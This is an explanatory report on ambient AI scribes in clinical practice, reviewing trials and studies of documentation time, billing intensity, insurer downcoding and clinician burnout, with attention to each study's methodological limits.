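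DAX users saved almost no measurable time, yet their questionnaire scores for well-being improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. For the two groups combined, work exhaustion fell by 0.27 points and task load by 35.8, both statistically significant changes. UCLA Health puts the improvement in burnout scores at about 7%, which fits a gain of 2.8 points on a scale with a 40-point range. One explanation is that scribes make notes less tiring to write without making them much quicker. Another is that physicians gave more positive answers because they had been given a new tool. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers say the well-being results need confirmation in larger trials at several centers.

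Physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant errors at 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild safety event. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), physicians also did not strongly agree that the drafts were at least as good as their own notes, which suggests that checking for errors may have used up a good part of the time saved.

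### The stepped-wedge trial in Wisconsin

The other trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, and used a scribe from Abridge. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it worked. Everyone who took part eventually got the scribe, and the researchers randomized only the date. This is called a stepped-wedge design, because a chart of who has the treatment looks like a staircase:

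| Group | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 practitioners) | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 (21) | Waiting | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 (23) | Waiting | Waiting | Scribe |

Practitioners who are still waiting serve as the control group, so the researchers can estimate how much everyone's scores changed over time and subtract it. Hospitals like the design because every participant eventually gets a scribe, which also makes recruitment easier. However, nobody is waiting after week 12, so the second half of the trial has no control group. The benefits seemed to last through those weeks, but a change that affected everyone at once could have produced the same result.

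The 66 practitioners were 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners. Nearly four in five were women, and 54 worked in family medicine, internal medicine or pediatrics. They had to see at least 20 outpatients a week, own an Apple device (the software ran only on those) and be willing to use the scribe.

The trial's two main outcomes were professional fulfillment and a burnout score that combines work exhaustion with interpersonal disengagement, both from the Professional Fulfillment Index. UW Health scored them from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, so the usual burnout cut-off of 1.33 becomes 2.33. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the burnout score fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) calls this a 20% reduction,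 but from the starting average of 2.49 it is closer to 18%. The change in points is safer to compare than the percentage, because the same drop would be about 30% on the 0-to-4 scale, where the starting average would be 1.49.

Fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.28. The researchers called the change non-significant even though the interval excludes zero, because the trial had two main outcomes and therefore two opportunities for a false positive. To account for this, they split the usual 5% error allowance and required P to be below 0.025 for each outcome. The interval implies a P value of about 0.04, which misses that threshold, but a small, real gain in fulfillment is quite plausible.

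Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and that the share with high fulfillment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. These are before-and-after figures, and in a group this small the drop in exhaustion amounts to about 14 people. The waves' starting burnout scores also differed by chance. Wave 3, which waited longest and so supplied most of the untreated weeks, began at 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 for the others. The statistical model accounted for each practitioner's own level, which should remove most of this problem.

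Time in notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) per day, scaled to an 8-hour workday, with an interval of 10 to 33 minutes. The reduction is somewhat larger than the 16 minutes in the JAMA study but smaller than the JAMA estimate for primary care, where most of the Wisconsin practitioners worked.

Work outside work appeared to fall even more, by 30 minutes a day, but a few extreme values produced much of that reduction. Scaling to 8 hours can create such values. If a physician has one appointment on a Friday and spends an hour that evening catching up on the week, the calculation could count that hour as 8 hours per workday. When the researchers dropped the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The reduction in time spent on notes held up in a similar check, at 20 minutes. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports the 30 minutes without this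 caveat, so readers of that summary could conclude that scribes save physicians half an hour every evening.

Practitioners wrote 71,487 notes during the trial and used the scribe for 38% of them, partly because two of the waves waited weeks for access. Practitioners had access for three-quarters of the trial on average, so if their workload was steady, they used the scribe for about half of the notes they wrote while they had it. Afshar and Baumann report median use of 71%, perhaps because they counted only notes for which a scribe was suitable. Only 22 patients declined the scribe.

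Professional coders also reviewed 6,110 notes and scored how well the documented diagnoses matched the billing codes. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the others averaged 5.94. Practitioners chose which visits to use the scribe for, so this comparison was not randomized. The trial team used an AI model to score note quality. Scores ranged from 3.97 out of 5 for synthesis to 4.99 for comprehensibility, with thoroughness at 4.57. Such models are poor at noticing what a note leaves out, so the thoroughness score is the least reliable.

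### Trials published in 2026

There is little newer randomized evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review from July 2026, mentions a randomized crossover trial of two scribes that found less burnout and less time spent on notes. In a crossover trial, each participant tries every option in turn, usually in random order, so researchers can compare each participant's own results across the options rather than compare them with those of colleagues who may type faster or slower.

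A month after that review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the research on scribes and workload. The best evidence among its 13 scribe studies still came from two randomized trials, one of them UCLA's.

### Perceived and logged savings

Physicians' impressions of time saved are much easier to collect than logs, and they are usually far more favorable. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* compared the two for 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the JAMA study's five centers. All had chosen to use a scribe made by Ambience and started between December 2024 and February 2025. The researchers collected logs for the 12 weeks before each physician's start date, skipped four weeks while the physician got used to the software, and then collected logs for another 12 weeks.

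Of the 252 survey respondents, 32.5% said the scribe significantly reduced their documentation time, 54.0% said it somewhat reduced it, and only ten people thought it had increased it. Average logged time also fell, from 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour to 17.3. But the physicians who reported the biggest reductions weren't reliably the ones whose logged time fell the most. A physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant reduction, compared with 43% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. The overall association between reported and logged reductions was not statistically significant.

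The fall of 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour equals 39 minutes per 8 hours, more than twice the JAMA estimate. It is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, so it probably includes changes that would have happened anyway. The researchers' other analysis gives a more cautious number. After adoption, each additional 10% of encounters with the scribe went with 0.5 minutes less documentation per scheduled hour. Physicians used it in 58.7% of encounters on average, so if the relationship is a straight line, the scribe accounts for

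0.05 × 58.7 ≈ 2.9 minutes per scheduled hour,

or about 23 minutes per 8 hours. The other 2 minutes of the fall would need some other explanation.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a wider gap between surveys and logs among 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health. Before the pilot, 25 of them said they spent at least 8 hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and three months later only 6 did, so many were reporting savings of hours a week. The logs of the 45 heaviest users showed 3.6 fewer minutes of pajama time per scheduled day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, a drop that could have been chance. Their note-writing time fell by 13.6 minutes a day. The surveys covered everyone and the logs only heavy users, but that should have made the logged savings look larger. The surveys were also not anonymous, which may have encouraged polite answers.

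A physician could misjudge the time because the work feels easier. In Hawaii, ratings of how mentally demanding notes were fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20. But the logs also miss some work. Epic's timer stops after five seconds of inactivity, so it misses pauses when a physician is trying to remember what the patient said. If a scribe removes those pauses, the logs will understate the time it saves. The timer also misses time spent reading a draft without scrolling, and scribes create more of that work, which would make the logs overstate the savings. It's hard to say which error is bigger.

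### Slow documenters and regression to the mean

The San Francisco researchers found that physicians who had spent the most time on notes saved the most time with scribes. By a rough calculation from their results, if an average physician saves 2.9 minutes per scheduled hour at typical levels of use, one who had spent 10 minutes more per hour than average on notes would save about 4.6 minutes, and one who had spent 10 minutes less would save about 1.3. The researchers suggest that health systems direct scribes to physicians who document slowly, which seems sensible because someone who already finishes a note in two minutes has little to gain.

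But part of such a pattern can appear even if scribes have no effect. Suppose two physicians both average 22 minutes of notes per scheduled hour over a year. In autumn, one sees several complicated new patients and logs 27 minutes, while the other has an easier season and logs 17. Both get scribes in December, and by spring both are back at 22. In a before-and-after comparison, the scribe seems to have saved the slower physician 5 minutes and added 5 minutes to the faster one's time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever researchers sort people by a measurement that is partly luck.

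Regression to the mean is less of a problem for the San Francisco study than the example suggests. Its researchers averaged 12 weeks of logs for each physician, and they estimated who gained most by comparing heavier and lighter use of the scribe after adoption, rather than comparing results before and after. Regression to the mean could still contribute if physicians coming out of a bad spell were also increasing their use of the scribe, because the estimated benefit would then include their recovery. The simple fall from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes is more vulnerable, because physicians may be more likely to volunteer for a scribe during a bad spell. A comparison group of equally slow documenters without scribes would show how much of the improvement would have happened without one.

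### Timing consultations in Singapore

For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), five trained observers sat in on consultations at Singapore General Hospital and timed nine clinicians directly instead of relying on logs. The hospital had built its own scribe, Note Buddy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The observers timed 169 consultations, 78 with the scribe and 91 without.

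| Per consultation | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Share of visit with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Length of visit | 11.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.1) |
| Total time, including preparation and notes | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes | −0.6 (−2.6 to 1.4) |

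"Documentation" here means all the time a clinician spent using the computer before, during and just after the visit. With the scribe, this included waiting for the draft, correcting it and pasting it into the EHR, since Note Buddy wasn't built in. The 15% saving is therefore fairly convincing as a net figure. Murray and colleagues measured a far larger saving, 69%, in simulated visits in Toronto, but didn't count the time spent reading the draft.

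Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes shift clinicians' attention towards patients but don't speed up clinics. The eye contact result supports the claim about attention. The claim about speed is less certain because the study was too small to rule out a saving of two and a half minutes per patient, which would matter a great deal in a busy clinic. Seven of the nine clinicians spent less time on documentation with the scribe.

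The nine were also a favorable group. Each had already used Note Buddy for at least 30 notes in the previous three months, and each chose which clinic session to do with it and which without. They knew what the observer was timing, so they may well have made more eye contact than usual, perhaps especially when using a tool meant to help with it. The observers only counted work finished around the visit, so the study did not measure work done in the evening.

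### Emergency visits at Stanford

Emergency departments are a harder test, with interruptions, noise and several patients at once. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10,344 encounters with 100 attending physicians at Stanford between February 2025 and March 2026. Physicians used DAX Copilot in 18.2% of those encounters. After adjusting for how sick patients were, where in the department physicians treated them and each physician's habits, the researchers estimated that the scribe saved 72.6 seconds of documentation per encounter during the shift, a 28% reduction. Notes written after the shift took 9.1 seconds longer, so a little of the work moved to after the shift. A peer-matched study of 99 outpatient clinicians using DAX, cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, also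 found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient, alongside an increase in after-hours work.

The main worry is that Stanford's physicians decided for each patient whether to use the scribe, and easy cases take less time to document with or without AI. Physicians used the scribe more for younger and less seriously ill patients, and 30% of the encounters with a scribe were by video, compared with 10% of the rest.

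Preiksaitis and colleagues tried several checks for this. The most useful was to measure tasks a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders and answering messages. If physicians had saved the scribe for easy patients, those tasks should have been quicker too, and mostly they weren't. Another check is much weaker than the researchers suggest. They shuffled the "scribe" labels at random among each physician's encounters 200 times, found an average effect near zero, and took this as evidence against confounding. But shuffling removes any link between scribes and easy patients along with any real savings, so the average would be near zero with or without confounding. The test only rules out chance, which was never a serious possibility with 10,000 encounters.

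The UCLA trial gives some reason for caution about the 28%. If DAX had saved that much in each visit where UCLA physicians used it, the average across all their notes would have fallen by 0.335 × 28%, or about 9.4%, which is right at the edge of the trial's confidence interval. The settings differ and DAX may have improved since the trial, but the savings at Stanford could also partly reflect which patients physicians chose to use it with.

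By the researchers' estimate, a physician who uses the scribe with all 20 of her patients would save 24 minutes per 8-hour shift. At the actual usage rate of 18.2%, she would use it with three or four patients and save about 4 minutes.

### Jefferson Health's October results

Jefferson Health, a Philadelphia-based system, published results in NEJM Catalyst in October 2026. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that scribe users closed charts up to 39% faster and that their pajama time fell by up to 16.6%. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. They also saved more than physicians in the JAMA study.

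"Up to" normally marks the best of several results, so the typical improvement was presumably smaller. Chart closure time usually runs from the visit to the signature on the note, and the chart spends most of that time waiting, so it doesn't measure how long the physician worked. A physician who signs at 3 pm instead of 6 pm closes the chart three hours sooner, even if she spends just as long writing. Faster closure is still useful because the next clinician can read the note earlier. Jefferson also has a public target to meet, a commitment to give clinicians back more than 10 million hours by 2028, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘High-tech and high-touch’*.

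### Why the percentages don't line up

| Study | Design | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomized, two months | Usual care | Time per note, with or without the scribe | 9.5% less |
| UCLA, DAX | Randomized, two months | Usual care | Time per note, with or without the scribe | 1.7% less, not significant |
| Wisconsin | Randomized start dates, 24 weeks | Practitioners still waiting | Note time per 8-hour day | 22 minutes less |
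| San Francisco | Before and after, 310 volunteers | The same physicians earlier | Note time per scheduled hour | 4.9 minutes (22%) less |
| Hawaii | Before and after, 45 heavy users | The same clinicians earlier | Note time per day | 13.6 minutes (21%) less |
| Singapore | Direct observation, nine experienced users | The same clinicians without the scribe | Computer time per consultation | 0.8 minutes (15%) less |
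| Stanford | Cohort, 10,344 emergency encounters | Encounters without the scribe | On-shift note time per encounter | 73 seconds (28%) less |

Ranking these results by percentage, with Stanford first and UCLA last, can mislead, because the same saving can be accurately reported as very different percentages. Suppose a physician sees 16 patients in 8 scheduled hours, uses a scribe for half of them and saves a minute each time. Suppose also that she used to spend the national averages of 2.3 hours on documentation and 5.8 hours on the EHR in total. Her notes took about 8.6 minutes each, so she saves 12% on every note she writes with the scribe. Across all her notes she saves 8 minutes, which is 6% of her documentation time and 2% of her total EHR time. On a day with only a half-day clinic, she would save 4 minutes.

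Converting between these units requires the number of visits, the share with a scribe and the baseline time, and published summaries often omit at least one of them. Even identical figures can measure different things. The San Francisco study also has a 9.5% figure, but it is the predicted drop in documentation time when a physician increases her scribe use by 33 percentage points.

Reviewers who pool such studies often divide each time saving by the spread of times in its sample, which gives a "standardized mean difference" without units. The results still vary a lot. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* puts the reduction in documentation time at 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that runs from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026,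 cites a pooled reduction of 0.72, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.99. Standardizing does not make a study of heavy users comparable to a study of everyone with a license.

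## Where the saved time goes: visits, billing and pay

A scribe saves small amounts of time, and how a clinician can use them depends on when they come. During a visit, she can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, as clinicians in Singapore did a little more often with a scribe. Between visits, she might answer messages or check test results. At the end of the day, she can go home sooner. If the saved minutes add up to a free slot, the clinic can book another patient, the only one of these uses that directly brings in money.

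Rotenstein and colleagues didn't track how clinicians at the five centers used the time they saved, though they suggest that some of it went to other EHR work. Only some groups clearly did less work after hours. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut their after-hours work by 19.7 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, and women cut theirs by 6.2 minutes. Attending physicians saw essentially no change, with an estimated increase of 0.2 minutes.

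### Extra visits at the five centers

Adopters delivered 0.49 more visits a week than expected without scribes (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits added 1.0 a week. For the rest, the estimate was 0.2, which could easily be due to chance. The frequent users already had more visits before they adopted scribes, 30.2 a week compared with 27.4, so they may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the scribe.

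Average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 for non-adopters. The extra visits attributed to scribes mostly reflect a smaller decline among adopters.

Groups that saved more time did not always add more visits. Primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours but added only 0.18 visits a week, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians in medical specialties saved less than half as much time but added 0.67 visits a week. One possible reason is that primary care schedules were already full, so clinicians who finished their notes sooner had no open slots to offer.

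To estimate revenue, the researchers multiplied each clinician's visits at each billing level by Medicare's 2025 payment rates. Using a scribe raised revenue by about $167 per adopter per month ($87 to $248), or $2,000 a year. That works out to $79 for each of the 2.1 extra visits a month, roughly what Medicare pays for an ordinary office visit. The extra visits could therefore account for the whole increase, although the researchers think higher billing levels may also have contributed. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, so the true increase is probably somewhat higher.

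### What an added visit takes back

An added visit uses up some of the time the scribe saved. Suppose a clinician has 14 scheduled hours a week, enough for 28 half-hour visits, and saves EHR time at the JAMA study's average rate. Over two weeks she saves

2 × (13.4 × 14 ÷ 8) ≈ 47 minutes.

If she adds one visit in those two weeks, a 20-minute appointment uses 43% of the saved time and a 30-minute appointment uses 64%. The visit also creates EHR work. Adopters still did 3.28 hours of work outside work per 8 scheduled hours, or about 12 minutes for each half-hour slot. If that work grows in proportion to visits, the added visit takes 32 to 42 minutes in total, leaving 5 to 15 of the 47 minutes saved.

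The result depends on her schedule. If the new patient fills a slot left empty by a cancellation, her working day doesn't get longer, though she loses time she might have spent on messages. With 35 scheduled hours, she would save about 117 minutes in two weeks, so one added visit would use a much smaller share of that time. But if her visits also rose by 1.7%, she would add more than one a week and lose about the same share of the time saved.

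### Visit levels and RVUs

Clinics can also earn more without seeing more patients, because insurers pay for office visits by level. The billing codes run from 99202 to 99205 for new patients and from 99211 to 99215 for established patients, those the practice has seen in the past three years. Since 2021, clinicians have chosen the level based on either the complexity of their medical decisions or the total time they spent on the patient that day. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the price difference between codes.

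Each code has a set number of relative value units (RVUs). TechTarget's *Study* describes RVUs as the measure of value that the federal Medicare agency uses to decide physician payment. Medicare multiplies the RVUs by a dollar rate, about $32.35 in 2025, and adjusts for local costs. The RVU total covers the physician's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, but contracts that pay physicians for productivity generally count only the work part.

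A fuller note can support a higher billing level for the same care. Suppose Dr. Weiss, from the earlier example, had typed only "High blood pressure. Switch to losartan." A professional coder might take that for one stable condition and choose level 3. The scribe's note records that Mr. Dunn's blood pressure is uncontrolled and that his current drug is probably causing swelling. Together with the new prescription, that supports level 4, for which Mr. Dunn or his insurer pays more.

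A scribe that suggests billing codes can include ones that physicians wouldn't always have added on their own, according to an April briefing from Advisory Board (2026). But when a visit is billed by time, a scribe that shortens note-writing could occasionally lower the billed visit level, because total time includes writing the note that day.

### UCSF's study of scribes and revenue

The most detailed evidence on productivity comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published in JAMA Network Open in January 2026. They compared 698 physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who didn't, using nearly 1.2 million outpatient encounters from January 2023 to April 2025. According to UCSF, adopters generated 1.81 more RVUs (5.8%) and handled 0.80 more encounters (2.8%) a week. Insurers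 denied the two groups' claims at similar rates.

More patients explain only about half of the extra RVUs. If RVUs rose by 5.8% and encounters by 2.8%, then RVUs per encounter rose by

1.058 ÷ 1.028 − 1 ≈ 2.9%.

Lead author A Jay Holmgren said it remains an important question whether the gains come from additional services or from changes in coding. The 2.9% could come from physicians doing more in each visit or seeing patients with more complex problems, or from physicians billing a higher level for the same work.

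UCSF values the gain at $3,044 per physician per year. That is 1.81 RVUs a week multiplied by Medicare's rate and by 52 weeks, which assumes no vacations. With 46 working weeks, it would be about $2,700. But Renard (2026) describes the units as work RVUs. If so, the calculation leaves out Medicare's payments for running costs and malpractice insurance, and the actual revenue would be higher.

The physicians were volunteers at a single health system that was also one of the JAMA study's five centers, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Harrop (2026), writing for MGMA, an association for managers of medical practices, describes another study of 220 primary care clinicians at a large Midwestern system. Their billed work RVUs rose by only about 2% over 150 days, while their documentation time savings grew from 7% to 15%.

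### Revenue compared with the price of a scribe

There is no reliable public price to compare with these estimates. In a blog post, Renard gives a range of $1,200 to $3,600 per physician per year, but this is only a rough guide.

| Estimate | Amount per clinician per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | About $2,000 in revenue | Five centers, everyone with access |
| UCSF | $3,044 in revenue | One health system, volunteers |
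| Renard | $1,200 to $3,600 in cost | Blog post |

On these figures, a scribe would probably pay for itself at the low end of the price range but not at the high end. The comparison slightly overstates the financial benefit because it uses revenue rather than profit. Extra visits need staff and exam rooms, and the subscription price may not cover training and technical support. Rotenstein and colleagues caution that costs vary too much for their estimate to settle whether scribes pay for themselves. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that Stanford researchers called the gains "modest" in an editorial on the UCSF study but said they could help offset subscription fees.

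Vendors report much larger sums. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system where revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month, six times the JAMA estimate, after it introduced an AI scribe. The health system billed 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits for established patients. These numbers come from a report on financial returns by Suki, which sells AI scribes, so they are probably better than a typical customer's results.

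### Accurate capture or inflated billing

Insurers and hospitals disagree about what such increases mean. One interpretation is that physicians used to bill too little because they were too busy to write down everything they did, and that scribes correct this. Mr. Dunn's visit, for which level 4 was correct, is an example. The other is that the software adds conditions or severity that the visit doesn't justify. If the scribe had written "possible heart failure" when Dr. Weiss had never considered it, and she had signed the note, the note could have supported a charge she hadn't earned.

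Trilliant Health favors the first reading. It examined office visits at six large health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 for new ones. But the study had no comparison group, and the billing rules changed partway through, so the six systems might have billed more visits at those levels even without scribes. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the share of physician office visits billed as 99214 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, before most physicians had scribes.

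Trilliant Health also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or physicians at unrelated health systems. This isn't very convincing, because software with a slight bias towards higher codes could inflate bills at many hospitals without anyone conspiring, especially if tired physicians accept its suggestions.

Documentation also appears fuller elsewhere. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 11% more work units per visit, and that documented diagnoses at Texas Oncology rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per encounter. It says only a chart-by-chart analysis could determine whether the added complexity was real.

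The best evidence for inflated billing concerns hospital stays. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. Insurers pay hospitals more for an admission with complications, such as anemia from blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025, while the share of admissions with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially rapid growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

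The audit is fairly strong evidence against that hospital system, but the insurer picked it because it was an outlier. The wider pattern fits both explanations. Other hospitals recorded the anemia in about 8% of maternity admissions throughout, so the hospitals with fast-growing rates may have been missing cases at first. Recording those cases would explain about half of their increase. The rise from 8% to 12% is harder to justify, since these hospitals ended with a transfusion rate close to everyone else's. Transfusions are an imperfect check, though, because doctors can treat milder anemia with iron.

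Wennberg and colleagues point out that the increases coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they didn't test whether hospitals with AI billed differently from those without it. The AI tools include software that searches records for billable diagnoses, which is separate from a scribe. Office visits also have different payment rules from hospital stays.

The same caution applies to national cost estimates. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing* estimates that more aggressive coding with AI tools may account for $663 million of spending on hospital stays and $1.67 billion or more on outpatient care. LaPointe's (2026) *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* reports that the association released a new figure in September of about $942 million over two years. The companies that sell the tools, which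 have money at stake just as insurers do, reply that they are correcting years of under-documentation.

Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Axios in April that insurers and providers had both seen coding intensity rise, particularly in 2025, but that good data for that year weren't yet available. AJMC (2026) reports that actuaries at 27 US health plans ranked AI-enabled "revenue optimization" as the leading driver of the cost growth they forecast for 2027. Patients may pay more even if that forecast is wrong, because insurers use such forecasts to set premiums.

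Auditors could compare transcripts, where they still exist, with the codes clinicians billed. This would show much better than claims data can whether higher codes reflect real details that earlier notes left out or details that were invented. Even if every higher code were accurate, spending would still rise because insurers agreed to today's prices when notes were less complete.

### How insurers are responding

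Pearson told Advisory Board that insurers can pay the higher bills, move expensive visits down to a cheaper level (called downcoding), or lower their rates. Digital Health Insights reports that on October 1, 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many mid- and high-level visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code.

We can't learn much about such policies from UCSF's finding on denials. The data ended in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began, and a claim that an insurer pays at a lower level might not count as denied.

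Hospitals object strongly to downcoding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that insurers rely on unsubstantiated allegations and often cut payments without reviewing the medical record. It also argues that clinicians already have a legal duty to code correctly. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

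Across-the-board cuts could hurt clinics that never had a scribe, because they would lose revenue without having made the gains the cuts target. These clinics tend to be smaller, rural or independent, and GAO, the US government's audit office, warns that small practices may be unable to afford these tools. Participants in a Peterson workshop generally preferred to adjust prices, for example by paying less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where billing suddenly jumps. In the longer term, insurers could change the RVUs to reflect the reduced effort.

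### Who decides what happens to the time

Employers often set the length and number of employed physicians' appointments, so they can decide whether the time a scribe saves goes to more visits. None of the five centers in the JAMA study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. An employer that shortened appointments from 30 minutes to 25 could add far more than 0.49 visits a week, even if the scribe didn't save five minutes per appointment.

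Many employers don't seem to have used the saved time for more visits. In an MGMA poll on May 12, 2026, 46% of 257 medical practice leaders said AI tools had made their clinicians more productive over the past two years, and 27% said the tools hadn't. Harrop reports that several leaders in the second group had seen less documentation time and burnout but no increase in visits.

Pay affects what physicians want to do with the saved time. A physician on a fixed salary earns nothing more from an extra visit and may prefer to go home. If her pay depends on RVUs, she earns more by seeing another patient and also by billing at a higher level, which takes no extra time. Most arrangements fall between the two. The American Medical Association's *How much of your physician compensation will come from salary?* describes pay as increasingly "blended", with salary for stability and incentives for productivity.

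Practice owners have the most freedom because they set their own hours and keep the revenue left after expenses, but they also have to buy the scribe. The American Medical Association leaves physicians who practice alone out of its analysis of pay methods because their income inherently depends on the practice's finances and productivity. For all these groups, US insurers still mostly pay for each service, which rewards more visits and procedures, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026). A physician who uses the saved time to listen longer usually brings in no extra revenue unless she bills the visit by time.

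In August, Doximity (2026) reported that 44% of the physicians it surveyed, and 50% of those in primary care, thought physicians should benefit financially if AI lets them do more clinical work in the same time. In a September briefing, Advisory Board (2026) described the position more strongly, as physicians benefiting "primarily", so the other 56% may have wanted to split the money rather than give it all to employers or insurers.

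If AI substantially cut the time and effort a service needs, 36% of physicians thought their compensation should change and 43% thought it should stay the same. Keeping the same payment for less work would raise their hourly pay. These results cover AI in general, not just scribes, and Doximity has a commercial interest in presenting AI as a way to earn more.

Employers may claim the saved time first. Hughes reports that a fifth of respondents already faced higher productivity expectations because of AI, and that 42% worried they would in the future. If an employer raises the number of RVUs a physician must produce before her bonus begins, she could end up seeing more patients for the same pay.

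## How scribes affect burnout

Health systems bought scribes to reduce burnout as well as to save time, and their reported reductions in burnout look much more impressive than the time savings. Most of the burnout results come from surveys of volunteers, with no comparison group.

### What physicians expect from AI

The American Medical Association asked physicians how, if at all, AI could affect their wellbeing and burnout. Of the 1,262 who answered, 73% selected a lighter administrative workload through automation, and 70% selected handing over some clinical tasks. In a separate question, 13% expected AI to harm stress and burnout. The share who expected it to help with "cognitive overload" rose from 48% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

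These are expectations about AI in general, not results from people who use scribes. A physician who has never used a scribe could select both answers. The question was also only about what AI *could* do, so a physician might select "automation" even if she doubts her employer will buy the software.

Many of the same physicians worry that AI will cause skill loss, and 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about it. Seventy percent rated their concern about current students and residents at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 28% were that concerned about their own skills. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians in their first ten years of practice (35%) and those in primary care (34%), where scribes seem to save the most time.

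Physicians may have been thinking of diagnostic software when they answered the survey, but scribes could affect skills too. A resident who writes an assessment from scratch has to decide what she thinks is wrong with the patient. If she edits a draft instead, she might skip that step. The burnout studies didn't look at whether scribes affect skills.

### Surveys before and after getting a scribe

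Researchers usually study how scribes affect burnout by surveying clinicians before they get a scribe and again some weeks later. In the study by Olson and colleagues, 451 clinicians at six health systems agreed to try Abridge's scribe in 2024, and 272 of them (60%) completed both surveys. The researchers excluded nine emergency clinicians and analyzed the other 263. Only 186 were included in the burnout result, mainly because one health system left out the burnout question. Among those 186, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7).

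The share of clinicians with burnout fell by about a quarter, from 51.9% to 38.8%. The paper also reports "74% lower odds" of burnout, which doesn't mean that three-quarters of the burned-out clinicians recovered. Odds are the share with burnout divided by the share without it, so they fell from 0.519 ÷ 0.481 = 1.08 to 0.388 ÷ 0.612 = 0.63, a drop of 41%. The 74% is larger because the statistical model estimates how the odds changed for an individual clinician. Many clinicians start well above or below the cut-off for burnout, so even a large change in their own odds may not move them across it.

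The average burnout score fell by 0.47 points on a 10-point scale, less than these percentages might suggest. That is roughly a fifth of a step on the original five-statement question. The average would fall by about the same amount if one clinician in five chose the next-milder statement and the rest kept their answers.

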